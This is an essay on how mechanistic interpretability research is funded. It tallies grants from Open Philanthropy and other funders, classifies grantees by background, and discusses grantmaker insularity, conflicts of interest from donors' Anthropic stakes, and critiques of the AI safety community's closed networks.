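The grant descriptions are partial evidence of how much funding went to mechanistic interpretability. Outside the 2022 awards, Open Philanthropy made twelve grants, worth about $7.4 million in total, for interpretability research, teaching or more interpretable networks. Only three of the descriptions use the word "mechanistic", and those grants account for 12% of the money. One of them, *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, was for Sam Marks's postdoctoral post. The other two descriptions apply the word to course materials by Geiger's group and by Sincxpress Education. Open Philanthropy described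 Bau's work as "interpreting large language models", and Good Ventures described Christopher Potts's simply as interpretability.

Open Philanthropy wrote these descriptions, so applicants may have used "mechanistic" much more often. It had also asked for mechanistic understanding in its 2021 call. But an established academic could evidently get a large grant whose public description didn't use the word, so the label seems to have mattered less to the largest funder than the joke implies. The label may have mattered more for attracting students.

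Saphra and Wiegreffe also warned that the alignment community might lose interest in mechanistic interpretability and that "some generous resources could disappear". Many people in the community became more skeptical in 2025, but the money has not obviously disappeared. Schmidt Sciences opened its interpretability pilot in 2026, and Coefficient Giving gave Wiegreffe a grant, though mainly for research on models' written reasoning.

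### Twenty-three grantees

The table classifies people by Saphra and Wiegreffe's rule, with an added category for academics from other fields. It includes everyone known by name who led research or built tools under an interpretability grant from Open Philanthropy, Longview, the Long-Term Future Fund or Manifund's regrantors. It also includes people whom Open Philanthropy later removed from its 2022 list. The amounts exclude the 2022 awards because Open Philanthropy never said how much each person received.

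| Route into interpretability | People | Number | Known grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLP | Belinkov, Geiger, Potts | 3 | $1.5M |
| Other academic fields, such as computer vision and neuroscience | Bau, Belilovsky, Fong, Ganguli, Grosse, Tamkin, Viégas, Wattenberg | 8 | $2.9M |
| AI safety community | Belrose, Bloom, Hoogland, Marks, Nanda, Rumbelow, Turner | 7 | $3.7M |
| Neither, or unclear | Li, Lin, MacDiarmid, Meyer, Wang | 5 | $0.1M |

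Some of these judgments are debatable. Marks trained as a mathematician, but Saphra and Wiegreffe cite his work as an example of mechanistic interpretability. Kevin Wang would belong in the safety row if he is the Redwood researcher of nearly the same name. The list also omits some recipients of small grants, including those who asked to remain anonymous.

Eleven of the 23 were academics from outside the safety community. They received about 70% of the money if the six researchers still on the 2022 list each received the average award. Belinkov and Bau shared a project called "An Initiative for the Interpretable Control of Artificial Intelligence", according to Technion's *Prestigious Grant Awarded to Prof. Yonatan Belinkov* (2023). If this was their 2022 award, the six researchers had at most five separate projects between them.

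Most of the safety community's total comes from one grant. Open Philanthropy gave the nonprofit EleutherAI $2,642,273 over four years for Nora Belrose to do interpretability research and hire others to help. Four years is twice the length of Bau's grants and long enough for a doctoral student to complete most of a degree.

Open Philanthropy also gave Harvard $1 million over two years for Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas to study whether language models represent their users and themselves as distinct agents. This is nine times Longview's grant to the pair, so it may have paid for more of their work on showing what a chatbot assumes about its user. Adding these two grants, the Sincxpress course and Alex Tamkin's $100,000 for a more interpretable architecture raises the strictest count of interpretability funding from $4.35 million to about $8.1 million. On that count, the field produced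 about five times as many papers as would be expected from its funding, down from nine.

Ten of the 23 people worked at universities, four at nonprofits or research groups, and one at a company. The other eight were independent or had no listed institution. Of the ten at universities, seven were in the United States, two in Canada and one in Israel, so none was at a university in Europe, Africa, Latin America or the rest of Asia. Funders rarely give a country for the other 13.

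People in the safety community founded or helped to found Redwood Research, FAR AI and Resolution, which all received large grants for general support. Professors outside that community mostly received grants for one project at a time, which gave them less freedom to change direction and less money to hire people.

None of the descriptions of Open Philanthropy's twelve grants mentions research on explaining an AI system's decision to the person it affects, such as someone refused a loan. Researchers in AI ethics have worked on this for years under the name of transparency. The omission reflects the funders' open aim of preventing catastrophes, but researchers working on such explanations would have found little to apply for among these grants.

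The funders don't name rejected applicants, so nobody can count them. Bergal and colleagues report that the Long-Term Future Fund accepted 37.4% of all applications, and their figures imply that it rejected about a quarter at the first screening. Other people never applied, and some of the professors missing from the table probably stayed away by choice. Saphra told Transformer for *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that academics used to distrust the AI safety community much as they would someone trying to convert them to a religion.

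### Grantmakers from the same field

The people who choose interpretability grants at Coefficient Giving used to do this kind of research. According to MATS, Jake Mendel came from Apollo Research, and his fellow program officer Max Nadeau had done research on interpretability and robustness. Two colleagues in operational roles came from GiveWell and the consulting firm Bain. MATS fellows who join the team get about as much freedom as a newly hired grantmaker, so future grantmakers may come from the programs that Coefficient Giving funds.

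Some smaller grants come from people who work at AI companies. Evan Hubinger, Timaeus's main early backer, works at Anthropic, and Nanda directs Manifund grants while working at Google DeepMind.

Grantmakers with research experience can tell a promising idea from a well-written application. One without it would struggle to judge whether a new way of decomposing a network's weights might work, and would have to ask an expert. For Leap Labs, Open Philanthropy relied mainly on one outside adviser. Hiring an expert as the grantmaker at least makes it clear who is responsible for the decision.

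Grantmakers can also check people they know faster than strangers. Suppose a grantmaker needs five hours to check an applicant she knows and 20 hours to check a stranger. In 100 hours she can check 20 acquaintances or five strangers. If a quarter of each group deserves funding, she finds about five good grants among the acquaintances and about one among the strangers. A stranger's project would have to be four times as valuable as an acquaintance's to justify the extra time. She can therefore end up funding mostly people she knows without meaning to favor them.

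A grantmaker's acquaintances probably share her taste in research. She will notice flaws in their plans but may miss an alternative that they have all overlooked. If most of the field's money passes through a few such grantmakers, researchers with an idea they find unappealing have few other places to seek funding. Open Philanthropy admitted a version of this problem in 2025, when it warned applicants that its list of topics reflected what its staff knew.

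That year, a critic whose AI policy group had failed to win money from these funders reviewed the biographies of AI safety grantmakers at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He found a few who had worked at charities outside effective altruism, but none who had made grants outside it. He thought this was why the funders had no detailed scoring rules like those he had used to evaluate homelessness services, which gave a program up to three points for enrolling its clients in health insurance. Without such rules, he argued, grantmakers can mistake personal liking for merit, and rejected applicants can't learn what to improve.

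His evidence came mostly from policy grants, and he had an obvious grievance. A fund manager told him that the Long-Term Future Fund deliberately employed people with different principles, and another grantmaker worried that applicants would game a published score. The complaint is weaker for interpretability, where Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences both published fairly detailed requirements. But it applies to general support and to grants that start with a private conversation, and many of the largest grants are made in these ways.

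Public safeguards against conflicts of interest are limited. Open Philanthropy describes its interpretability grants in only a sentence or two, too little to show whether anyone recused themselves because of a personal tie. Manifund relies mainly on disclosure, which didn't stop one regrantor from funding a project at his own organization but did let others see and criticize the decision.

### Donors with a stake in Anthropic

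Several donors also have a financial tie to one of the leading interpretability teams. Anthropic raised $124 million in its first large funding round, in May 2021. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led the round. Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, the main donors behind Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences respectively, also invested. Five months later, Open Philanthropy published a definition of interpretability by Olah, who had joined Anthropic by then.

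The donors were worried about AI before they invested in Anthropic, and their grants don't look like a scheme to raise the value of their shares. A few million dollars for university research could hardly affect a company of Anthropic's size, and anyone, including its competitors, could read the resulting papers. Open Philanthropy also gave low priority to small improvements in sparse autoencoders, a method Anthropic had helped make popular.

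The conflict would be more serious for research that might embarrass Anthropic. An independent lab might find that Anthropic's methods for detecting deception miss the most dangerous cases. The lab's next grant could depend on a donor whose fortune partly depends on the company's reputation. Even if the donor never interferes, the lab's managers may hesitate to publish.

In early 2026 another critic extended this argument to donations by Anthropic's employees. He thought that people with the same employer, friends and financial interest would tend to support work compatible with the company's plans, though he didn't accuse anyone of bad faith. He predicted that within five years money from Anthropic shares would supply more than 40% of AI safety nonprofits' funding, and that groups calling for binding limits on AI companies would grow more slowly than average. He said that a majority of funding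 from outside the industry, among other things, would prove him wrong. It is too early to check his predictions because most employees can't yet sell their shares.

### How closed is the community?

An article in Transformer collects much of the recent criticism of AI safety as an insular field. Researchers, funders and company staff often live in the same few cities, and some are friends, housemates or couples. The writer worries that they may mistake agreement among themselves for truth, and cites the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability as an example. When the AI professor David Krueger asked safety researchers in 2023 why they didn't publish in ordinary academic venues, one reason they gave was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, so at least some criticism of this circle is funded from within it.

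Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at CITP, a Princeton research center, argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism and existential risk have become one community with its own way of producing knowledge. According to the center, they examined web forums, career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. A student might read the same few books as everyone else, join a forum, enter a competition, and then get a job with people who took the same route. In *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed says that people on the forums build on one another's work very quickly and without peer review because they think the problem is urgent.

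The study, published in 2024, describes these practices in detail, but its authors deliberately didn't examine neighboring communities closely, so they can't show that AI safety is more closed than, say, AI ethics or academic NLP. They began in 2022 by examining the grants of the FTX Future Fund, which was unusually lavish. The study appeared in a special issue whose editors, according to Tech Policy Press, think that the power and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can say. Few contributors to that issue were likely to argue the other side, though none of this makes the findings wrong.

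In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) mapped who wrote with whom in 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. By their main measure, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, and ethics researchers kept to themselves almost as much as safety researchers did. However, about half of the researchers in the map had used terms from both fields, so the two are less separate than that figure suggests. The data exclude forum posts and preprints, where the mechanistic interpretability community published most of its early work.

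Insularity does more harm when nobody checks the results. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded ten alignment papers, two of them on mechanistic interpretability, and found that none cited an independent check of its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations seriously. With a sample that small, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%. The usual defense is that the field moves too fast to wait for review. Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn told Transformer that three months at the frontier of AI are like three years elsewhere, and even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. A funder could pay another group to repeat an important experiment after the results are released, which would take almost none of the original authors' time.

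Members of the community also disagree with one another. McLean (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* and found more opposition to standard views than he had expected. Some of the strongest criticism of interpretability came from Redwood and other groups with the same donors. But people who argue fiercely about circuits can still agree on which problems matter, and their argument does little to help a researcher who cares about a different problem.

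The funders' best defense is that many of their calls are open to anyone, including newcomers to the subject. *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*, a listing for the Schmidt Sciences pilot, describes a call open to applicants worldwide and to international teams. The listing appeared on an effective altruism website, among other places, so the people most likely to see it there already knew the community. An open call also does little for a researcher in Nairobi or São Paulo who has never met anyone who can explain what the reviewers want.

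Government programs such as AI Forge give researchers some alternatives to the older funders. New funders could help more, especially if they hire people with other backgrounds, but so far Lightcone Commons and the OpenAI Foundation have both recruited people from the older funders.
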